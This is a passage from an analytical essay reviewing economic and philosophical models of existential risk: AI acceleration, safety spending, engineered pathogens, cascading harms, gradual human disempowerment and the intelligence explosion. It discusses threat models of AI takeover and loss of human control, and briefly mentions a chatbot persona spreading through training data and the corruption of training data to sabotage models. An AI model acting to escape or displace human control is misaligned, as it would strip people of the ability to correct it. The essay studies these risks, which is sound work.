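| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

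When γ is 2 or 3, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, and people in rich countries are already close enough to that limit that even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives can justify more, because they can directly offset the lives at stake.

In this model, caring more about the future can make people accept either less risk or more, depending on what AI does for health. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because the longer lives of all later generations count for more. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. As he says, many people feel the two are not equivalent, and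 anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

None of this makes speed dangerous in itself. Two years of AI-driven growth at 10 per cent add about as much as ten years of ordinary growth at 2 per cent. If each year of AI use carries a 1 per cent risk, gaining that growth through AI would carry a 2 per cent risk. But if people were going to use the same AI later anyway, using it now would only bring the risk forward. Jones leaves out the possibility that safety research might lower the risk while people wait. Houlden (2024) added it in a post extending *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

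### Safety work that takes time

Jones later put safety spending at the centre of a model. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), AI poses a single danger at a known date, and the chance of catastrophe is

(1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−as</sup>,

where δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody does anything, φ is the part of it that money can remove, s is the share of output spent on safety each year, and a measures how well the spending works. Jones's main example has a risk of 1 per cent, half of it removable, and a date ten years away. A whole year's output would eliminate half of the removable part.

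American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average output per head. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output on reducing the risk every year for the decade, which would bring it down to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people already alive. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The inputs to the AI calculation are guesses, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

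Jones varies the date as well, which gives a direct answer to the question about acceleration.

| Years until the danger arrives | Best spending, share of output per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 0.62% |

In Jones's model, bringing the danger forward from twenty years away to ten raises the remaining risk slightly, even though people spend more on safety each year to make up for lost time. If they spent nothing, the risk would be 1 per cent on any date. Good safety policy is therefore a reason to wait in this model, because safety spending builds up, like money spent on a flood wall before a storm. For Trammell and Aschenbrenner it is a reason to hurry, because safety spending in their model protects people only in the year they spend it, and the advantage of moving ahead is that richer people spend more on safety.

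Wealth can also make the danger worse. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in which AI takes over most decisions. In the best one, AI's goals match human flourishing and people become extremely rich. In another, AI kills everyone at once. In yet another, people prosper, but the hazard of extinction rises with their consumption, and the chance of catastrophe is again 1 − e<sup>−X</sup>.

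Growiec and Prettner think that output could eventually grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year in a fully automated economy. As an illustration with invented figures, if the hazard of catastrophe were 0.01 per cent in the first year and rose by 25 per cent annually, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 3 per cent after twenty years, 28 per cent after thirty and 95 per cent after forty. If technology leapt ahead by ten years, the eventual outcome would be the same, but the catastrophe would probably come a decade sooner.

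They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce such risks, and might prefer not to develop this kind of AI at all if some risk remained. As in Jones's first paper, the preference against development depends on a ceiling on the value of consumption. Without a ceiling, enough wealth can outweigh the danger, although the planner would still pay heavily to reduce it.

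### Faster science and engineered viruses

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) draws more on forecasts. Clancy, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then asks whether faster science would still be worthwhile if it also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. In his model, the annual danger rises sharply once they can do this.

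If civilisation is certain to survive, the benefits of science outweigh the new dangers as long as those dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or 12 million in a population of eight billion. The forecasts Clancy trusts most are well below this. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that a pathogen will have killed more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period.

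| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters expect engineered pathogens to become a greater threat than the others during the century. They disagree much more about how severe the harm could be. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply 20 times the annual mortality and 140 times the annual extinction risk that the superforecasters' do.

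Extinction can reverse the verdict on science. In its simplest form, the test is whether

benefit of faster science > added chance of extinction × value of the future.

Under the specialists' forecasts, one version of Clancy's model implies that faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the risk were 140 times smaller, simple proportion would raise that threshold to at least 14,000 years. Most policymakers would consider it absurd to value the future that highly, but a longtermist who expects humanity to last as long as a typical mammal species would value it far more.

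Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at roughly 6 per cent, and advises treating that risk separately from the general case for science. This advice makes sense if we can get protections against engineered viruses without slowing science, since a small chance of extinction is then a poor reason to hold back all of medicine. It helps less if faster science keeps creating the danger before anyone has the protection.

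In Clancy's model, whether a ten-year acceleration would increase the danger depends on what ends the danger. He imagines that AI, developing outside the universities, eventually provides a defence against bioweapons. If it does so on a fixed date, bringing the dangerous discoveries forward by ten years adds ten years of exposure. If biology provides the defence, faster science may bring both the discoveries and the defence forward, or even shorten the time between them.

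### Waiting for superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that delaying superintelligence for more than a few years is often too long. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die fairly soon if medicine does not improve. Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier utilitarian case for accepting millions of years of delay.

He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent AI could stop ageing and give them about 1,400. If p is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases their life expectancy when

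(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the right-hand side would stay at 40 but the 1,400 would become 60, and the limit would drop to 33 per cent.

Bostrom also asks how long people should wait to launch AI while researchers make it safer. With an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year, so 22 per cent would die during a ten-year delay. If launching now carried a 20 per cent risk, even perfect safety in ten years' time would not make up for those deaths. If the risk were 50 per cent, the delay would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 37 per cent. These calculations count every year of life equally. Bostrom finds that discounting later years generally favours a longer wait. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, however, discounting can favour an earlier launch.

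In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers first have the real system to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

In all these calculations, launching earlier gives up some safety progress and so makes an AI catastrophe more likely. Bostrom argues that the extra risk is often worth taking, not that acceleration makes humanity safer. In his post introducing the paper, he says he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

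The two aims can conflict. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as safety research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than is lost through the delay. For people now alive, the loss is 2.5 per cent a year. For humanity's survival, it is only the background risk of some other catastrophe, which is 0.1 per cent a year on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure. If research improves the odds by 1 per cent a year, people who care only about their own lives should launch at once, while people who want humanity to survive should wait. An earlier post, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, found that a few per cent of risk could be a rational gamble for humanity, and raised the concern that selfish actors should be willing to take more.

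In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper outright, reading it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom could reply that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, so his standard is broader than the one they normally use. But that standard still leaves out what most concerns existential-risk researchers, and many people who are neither longtermists nor selfish would want their grandchildren to be born.

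### What a ten-year acceleration would do

| Model | Effect on total risk | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger from having technology | Lowers it by 0.7 points | Safety effort rises with wealth |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger from inventing | Could go either way | How steeply danger rises with pace |
| Jones, use of AI | None, if people would use the AI later anyway | Speed does not change the risk of each step |
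| Jones, safety spending | Raises it slightly | Protection builds up over time |
| Growiec and Prettner, mounting hazard | None, but catastrophe comes sooner | Danger keeps growing with consumption |
| Clancy | Raises it if the danger ends on a fixed date | Whether faster science also brings the defence |
| Bostrom | Raises the risk from AI | Safety research continues during the wait |

The discount rate matters least here. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result holds at any discount rate, although more patient planners do more for safety. For Jones and Bostrom, the rate affects how much danger people should accept, but not whether faster development creates more danger.

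Assumptions about safety spending matter far more, and there is little evidence to settle them. Clancy cites signs that rich countries spend more on safety as they grow. Health takes a rising share of research budgets, and in the United States the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But unlike medicine, which mostly protects the people who buy it and their families, protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation. Even so, Jones considers spending 1 per cent of American output justified in most of his simulations, and that would be more than $250 billion.

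The models also differ on ideal spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration starts with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and Jones's main example has a risk of 1 per cent over ten years, which is about the same. Yet their planner spends nothing on safety for another 25 years, while Jones's spends 15.8 per cent of output straight away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this delay an unappealing feature of their equation, and show that a small change to the equation would make spending start earlier. Given such different results from similar risks, a gain of 0.7 percentage points is too small to be much of a reason for speeding up.

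These models mostly leave out competition between countries, because a single planner usually chooses for everyone. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. In a variation on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with the same parameters, two equal rivals each set their own safety rules and count only their own citizens' lives. Once they have begun to spend on safety, the hazard at any level of technology is about 1.7 times what a single planner would allow. But both still become more careful as they get richer, so a ten-year leap still lowers total risk. Rivalry reverses this result only if it stops wealth from making countries more careful, for example because each spends the proceeds of growth on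 staying ahead of the other.

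## Harms that build up without a single catastrophe

In most of the economic models, a catastrophe has some chance of happening each year, and until it happens people are no weaker than before. In reality, one harm often leaves people less able to cope with the next. A country that has just fought a war may have too few doctors to contain an epidemic, and people who stop trusting their government during the epidemic may ignore its warnings about the next one. Cremer and Kemp therefore think existential-risk researchers are wrong to take hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone.

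### Risks and risk factors

Ord deals with indirect dangers by separating risks from risk factors. A risk factor is not an existential catastrophe itself, but it makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the usual example, a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war, but the countries fighting it could use nuclear weapons or spend heavily on inventing something worse.

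Ord estimates that great-power wars effectively add more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). That is over a hundred times his figure for all natural risks together and more than ten times his figure for nuclear war. Most of the danger he sees in great-power war must therefore come from other sources, perhaps new biological weapons or careless use of AI.

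Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone knows enough to draw Ord's line. Economists struggle to forecast national output a year ahead, and historians still disagree about whether one disaster can change humanity's course. Ord treats unaligned AI as a direct risk, though he calls the case for it the most speculative in his book. Climate change has far better evidence behind it but ranks much lower. Cremer and Kemp suspect that speculative dangers rank highly because complete stories about them are easier to tell, and warn that researchers who look for a single killer "will end up writing science fiction".

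They would ask instead how much a process or event adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world when it happens. That question is very close to how Ord measures a risk factor, and answering it takes just as much knowledge. If nobody can forecast output a year ahead, nobody can confidently say how much three degrees of warming adds to the chance of extinction. The objection is stronger against using the distinction to set priorities. Cremer and Kemp say that Ord prioritizes direct risks, yet by his own numbers great-power war matters more than nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and every natural hazard combined.

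### When the spraying stops

In Cremer and Kemp's geoengineering example, another disaster stops the spraying of reflective particles, and the warming they masked returns. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) examines the proposal in detail. While the spraying lasts, greenhouse gases may build up faster than before, because governments with a technical fix may feel less pressure to cut emissions. If the spraying stops, the cooling fades after several months. Decades of masked warming then arrive very quickly, while the survivors of the first disaster are still trying to grow food.

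Tang and Kemp call this a latent risk because it stays dormant until something else sets it off. They doubt that the spraying alone would cause a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10 to 25 per cent of the world's population and the disruption of a critical global system.

Some invented figures show how large such a risk could be. Suppose the programme runs for a hundred years, and each year has a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster big enough to stop it. The chance that the hidden warming returns at some point is

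1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> = 39 per cent.

If in half of those disasters somebody could restart the spraying in time, the figure would fall to 22 per cent.

The main dispute is over whether anyone could restart the spraying. Tang and Kemp accept that resuming within those first months would prevent the shock, and that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk. The forum post *climate change geoengineering and existential risk* argues that people overstate the danger of a sudden stop, and that spraying could remove the existential risk from climate change, which it puts at arguably around 1 per cent. But restarting takes aircraft, fuel and a working government. Some country might still have all three after a pandemic, but perhaps not after a nuclear war. Even without such a disaster, operators might have to cut the spraying within weeks in one hemisphere and increase it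 in the other after a large volcanic eruption. Tang and Kemp think governments would have to manage the programme almost perfectly for several decades, but they do not claim to know whether this would be worse than the warming it prevents.

### Two ways to trace the connections

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, reprint two frameworks from 2018 that try to include such connections. Liu, Lauta and Maas write existential risk as a product:

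risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

On their account, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", while exposure brings the two together. Halving any one of the three halves the risk. A government that cannot stop a foreign laboratory from making a virus can therefore still halve the risk by halving its people's vulnerability with better vaccines.

Liu, Lauta and Maas also sort vulnerabilities by whether they come from human nature or where people live, from a failure to act, from bad actions, or from deliberate choice. Two nuclear powers choose to be vulnerable, for example, when they leave their cities undefended so that neither dares to strike. The authors worry most about "boring apocalypses", in which several weaknesses slowly bring down a civilisation without any spectacular hazard. They also fear that politicians will seize on a simple technical remedy, such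 as paying for AI safety research, and then consider the problem solved.

Liu, Lauta and Maas admit that two of the equation's terms, vulnerability and exposure, hardly matter for a physics experiment that makes the whole region of space uninhabitable. Multiplying the three terms also works best for one hazard at a time. In the geoengineering case, the spraying makes people more vulnerable to nuclear war, so anyone who estimated the terms for each hazard separately would still miss the danger.

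Avin and colleagues come closer to capturing such harms by asking, for each possible disaster, which system that people depend on would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. If nobody could deflect an asteroid, for example, its impact would spread dust through the air and block the sunlight that crops need. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could ruin harvests in the same way. Producing food without sunlight would help against all three, which a researcher who studied only asteroids might not notice.

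The institutions that oversee a technology can have conflicts of interest. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. The accident was a local disaster, but a government that badly wants its own AI companies to beat foreign ones could have the same conflict.

Neither framework provides the missing probabilities. *The need for a new narrative*, a paper for the UN's disaster-risk office, argues that formal risk assessment doesn't suit threats that cascade through complex systems, and proposes using precaution and fixed limits instead of probabilities. Such limits are much harder to state for surveillance or public distrust than for something measurable, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

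### How existing AI could add to other dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea of risk factors to AI. They start from systems that existed in 2022 or were already in development, and do not assume that anyone will build a machine as intelligent as a person. The table shows the main paths they trace.

| Starting point | What changes | Which existential risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| States compete over AI | Less care over safety, more tension, less money for other dangers | Unaligned AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics |
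| Algorithms choose what people read | More anger and false information, less political compromise | Pandemics, climate change, nuclear war |
| Governments buy AI surveillance | The state knows more about its citizens and has more power over them | Permanent dictatorship |
| AI tools help with biology | Malicious people can design pathogens more easily | Engineered pandemics |
| Companies train large models | Greater energy use and emissions | Climate change |

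Social media could gradually weaken a society's response to a pandemic. A company earns more from advertising when users stay longer, so it trains an algorithm to hold their attention, which angry and frightening posts do well. People come to trust different sources, and some come to believe that a vaccine is a plot. When a virus deadlier than Covid arrives, too few people accept the vaccine or stay at home, and a divided parliament cannot agree on what to do. The false stories that spread about Covid vaccines make the later steps plausible, though a pandemic as mild as Covid cannot show how people would behave if a virus killed half of those it infected.

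These paths cannot all matter equally. On Ord's estimates, doubling the existential risk from climate change would add 0.1 percentage points to the total, while raising the risk from engineered pandemics by only a tenth would add 0.33. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no such estimates. They also deliberately set aside most of AI's benefits, so their diagram shows how AI could make the world more dangerous, but not whether it does on balance. Liu, Lauta and Maas point out that the same AI surveillance that might catch somebody engineering a virus might also help a dictator find opponents, or reveal hidden nuclear weapons and tempt a rival to strike first.

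The path from rivalry to neglected safety work to catastrophe has better support now than it had in 2022. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reports that the American government regards the country's AI industry as critical to its military dominance, and that China is spending heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. This confirms the first step, rivalry, but the later steps need evidence of their own.

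### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The paths that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe still mostly end in familiar disasters, such as a nuclear war. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether the smaller harms could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many lesser disruptions weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a permanent collapse.

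Her account has four stages. A small disturbance occurs first, such as a fault in a trading program. It spreads through connected systems as other programs react to falling prices. The effects then reinforce one another, as when bank failures lead to unemployment and unemployment leads to unrest. Eventually the system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, as glass shatters under rising pressure.

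She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fake evidence have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems alone, but if it has them all, it may be unable to pay for repairs or even agree on what has gone wrong.

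Kasirzadeh contrasts this with Ord's statement that by catastrophe he means "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in total. Ord's view is broader than this statement suggests, since he also allows for a gradual move into an AI-controlled future.

Greaves's definition, based on expected value, helps to reconcile the two. Suppose that each year for 25 years an unforeseen setback destroys a tenth of the remaining value of humanity's future. By the end 93 per cent is gone, which passes both of the thresholds she considers, but no single year took more than 10 per cent of the original value. These years amount to an existential catastrophe only if one counts them as one long event. Suppose instead that after the third setback the rest become unavoidable. Most of the expected value disappears at that point, so a slow process can have a decisive moment that nobody notices,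 even if daily life looks much the same for another decade.

In the most direct criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, Jedlička objects that her feedback loops only ever make things worse and that her society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people who lose their jobs or their privacy form unions and parties, and may force a change of course. This is a fair complaint about the scenario's emphasis, but Kasirzadeh does include some resistance. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and in one of her loops citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. The two disagree about whether resistance or the response to it would prevail, and neither a thought experiment nor a general appeal to history can settle that.

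The scenario also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent. Fragile societies collapse more easily, but fragility does not stop their descendants from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie, so she shows that an accumulative catastrophe is a coherent possibility but not how near it is.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future even if nothing collapses. They observe that economies, states and cultures treat people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. Besides voting and choosing what to buy, people do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police. If AI takes over these roles, much of the pressure to treat people well disappears.

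In the economy, the process begins when AI can do a job better or more cheaply than a person. Companies that keep their human staff lose business to competitors that replace theirs. Workers then lose income, and with it their influence over what anyone produces. Young people see little point in training for work that will soon vanish, which makes employers depend on AI even more. Eventually automated firms mostly serve one another and outbid people for land and energy, so food and housing become expensive even though the economy looks very rich.

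The state could change in a similar way. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to the rulers of oil states, who can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and often ignore everybody else. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and serve in its army. A government with automated offices and weapons might not need them, and it would have no soldiers who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

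Culture could also escape human control. In the past, a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated, a belief could spread however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's chatbot. Users made it famous, their conversations became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

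The obvious fix for a problem in one of these areas can cause a problem in another. If most people lost their wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then live on payments from a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their new wealth to lobby against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because people as a whole could lose control even if every owner got what they asked for. They know of no concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

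Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer decide anything important. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, but someone who judges a future only by how well people live might find little wrong with it.

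Jedlička thinks neither outcome is likely to arrive so smoothly. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He cites recent examples of resistance to AI, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and a screenwriters' strike over rules for using AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union's stronger labour protections may cushion job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI, so a worldwide and permanent loss of power seems improbable to him.

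This is a serious challenge to the prediction but a weaker one to the mechanism. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' revolts were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers. Studios needed their writers in 2023, but writers who waited until AI could produce scripts as good as theirs would have much less bargaining power, which is what Kulveit and colleagues predict. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people organise before they lose their leverage, and faster AI development would leave them less time.

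Uneven adoption of AI protects people only if the cautious countries can withstand competition from the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that keep people in charge of defence and industry to fall behind those that don't. China's tight political control is a doubtful safeguard, since a party strong enough to restrain AI companies may also be strong enough to use their products against its critics. Jedlička himself cites evidence from 2025 that some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects. His forecast also includes fighting between people who depend on the AI industry and those it has ruined, and he thinks the greatest disruption might come from the mere expectation of very powerful AI.

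Economic statistics can test some of these claims. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that labour's share of American output had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and they propose tracking it. A lasting fall would support their first step, but it would not show that people in general had lost control, because the money might have gone to human shareholders. They would therefore also measure how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision.

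### What makes a slow harm existential

A slow process gives people time to notice it and change course, so explaining why its harm would be permanent takes a different argument than it does for a nuclear war or an asteroid. A harm can be irreversible or affect everybody without being existential. The death of a language's last speaker may be an irreversible loss, but humanity's prospects survive it, and a worldwide recession affects everybody but is temporary.

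A gradual harm becomes existential when it destroys most of what humanity could have hoped for and leaves nobody anywhere able to recover it. The most important question is whether people could still undo the damage if they wanted to. Even a terrible state of affairs may not last as long as people can vote, strike, publish, move abroad or rebel with some hope of success. The reach of the harm also matters, because if a few large countries are spared, they may shelter refugees, preserve knowledge and offer an example to follow.

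Mass unemployment does not meet this test on its own. If 40 per cent of workers lost their jobs but kept their votes, the next government could tax the companies that had replaced them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and concludes that much of the risk management would come late in the process, by making sure people's needs are met. That is reasonable if governments still have a motive to meet those needs. Job loss is better described as a risk factor whose danger depends on whether people also lose their political power.

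Surveillance is more dangerous in this respect because it directly weakens people's ability to correct harms. A government that can identify the organisers of a protest before they meet can prevent the protest. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research that found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in both advanced democracies and closed autocracies. But citizens of a democracy can still vote to take the cameras down, and even a dictator needs people to act on what the cameras record. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, and its regime still fell in 1989, partly because the security forces did not fire on the crowds. Surveillance would become an existential danger if machines also did the work of enforcement and no free country remained to put pressure on the regime. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen raise the possibility of a stable regime of this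 kind but don't estimate how likely it is.

Concentrated power is the hardest of the three to judge. Jedlička writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. They compete with one another, and governments can still bargain with them. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, but the dispute ended in an agreement. That would change if one company or government controlled AI systems that could run the economy, the civil service and the army without anyone's cooperation. It could then ignore strikes, elections and mutinies, and if it also had no foreign rival, nobody outside the ruling group could correct its mistakes. The rulers still could, so this would be less final than a drift in which no human is in charge. Whether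 humanity would have lost its potential depends on how likely the rulers or their heirs would be to give the power back.

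## AI that speeds up technology as a whole

Unemployment, surveillance and concentrated power come from what people do with AI systems. AI could also be dangerous less directly, by helping scientists and engineers invent other technologies faster. Even an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly and never sought power could help produce a century's worth of inventions in a decade, leaving the world much less time to adapt to them. AI would then increase the risk, but the hazards themselves might be viruses, weapons or machines that have little to do with AI.

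### A century of progress in ten years

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think AI will probably cause something like the compressed century, with its 31-hour missile crisis, that they imagine in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill helped to found longtermism, so the paper shows how far a leading longtermist accepts that the pace of invention is a problem.

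*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. In 2025, the amount of research-like work that AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Developers were training their largest models with 4.5 times as much computing power each year, and each year they were also finding methods that needed only a third as much for the same result. Together, these trends let a company run roughly ten times as many copies of an equally capable model on the same chips each year. The stock of chips available for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying the two gives the 25-fold growth.

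A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the human rate. This has little effect on the world's total research while AI contributes only a very small share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's contribution will probably equal that of humans within twenty years, and possibly within ten. After that, the total would grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

More research effort does not bring a proportional increase in discoveries. To allow for this, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

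annual growth of technology = α × S<sup>0.75</sup> × A<sup>−2.4</sup>,

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects duplicated work: doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by only 68 per cent. The exponent −2.4 reflects the fact that people find the easy ideas first. Once technology has doubled by this measure, the same effort produces progress at less than a fifth of the old rate. With human effort growing by 4 per cent a year, technology grows steadily at 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent.

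To make technology advance ten times as fast for ten years, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 per cent a year. By the end of the decade it would have multiplied by

21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 620.

In the paper's conservative scenario, developers can no longer enlarge their training runs once AI has matched human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the paper's formula, that growth produces more than three hundred years of progress.

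Thinking is only part of research. Cells take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for their patients, and a laboratory can use only so many ideas at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these limits will slow progress, but they argue that mathematics, computer science and much of computational biology need few physical experiments. A vast supply of AI labour, they add, could plan the remaining experiments far better and get more out of old data. Even allowing for the obstacles, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

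The result depends heavily on the formula relating research effort to progress. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an objection they credit to the economist Philip Trammell, that researchers may gradually run out of tasks they can do in parallel, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise the growth rate of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. A century of progress in a decade requires average growth of 15 per cent, and they admit that their case is no longer clear under this assumption. It is weaker than the footnote suggests, because growth would reach 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade. If effort rose fivefold each year, growth would average about 10.6 per cent, producing some 70 years of progress in ten, or less if ideas also became harder to find.

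Seventy years of invention compressed into ten would still overwhelm most governments. But changing a single equation can reduce the forecast from three centuries of progress to less than one, so the forecast is a reason to prepare but too uncertain to use as a timetable.

Two more feedback loops could speed up technological development. AI systems might improve the software that runs AI, and the improved systems could then improve it again. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of that at roughly even. Robots might also build the factories that make more robots. Manufacturing has always needed some human labor, and without that limit industrial output might double every few years or even months. This growth could increase danger as well as wealth, since an economy a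 thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many warheads.

### The problems besides misaligned AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse object to the view that everything depends on whether AI shares human goals. On this view, misaligned AI would take over and aligned AI would solve all remaining problems. Their paper lists AI takeover as one of ten "grand challenges". Another covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and the table gives an example of each of the other eight.

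| Challenge | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Destructive technology | A state secretly builds an armed, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth |
| Concentrated power | A ruler with an obedient machine army no longer needs the loyalty of soldiers |
| Locked-in values | A regime keeps replacing its AI officials with copies of one perfectly loyal system |
| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of possibly conscious AIs before any law protects them |
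| Space | The first country to exploit resources beyond the Earth makes a brief lead permanent |
| Competition | Countries that neglect safety grow faster, and careful ones lower their standards to keep up |
| Public reasoning | AI argues persuasively for falsehoods, or people grow so wary that they ignore good arguments too |
| Abundance | Enormous new wealth reaches only a few people |

Some of these problems overlap with gradual disempowerment, and several have nothing to do with AI design. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of the difficulties of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

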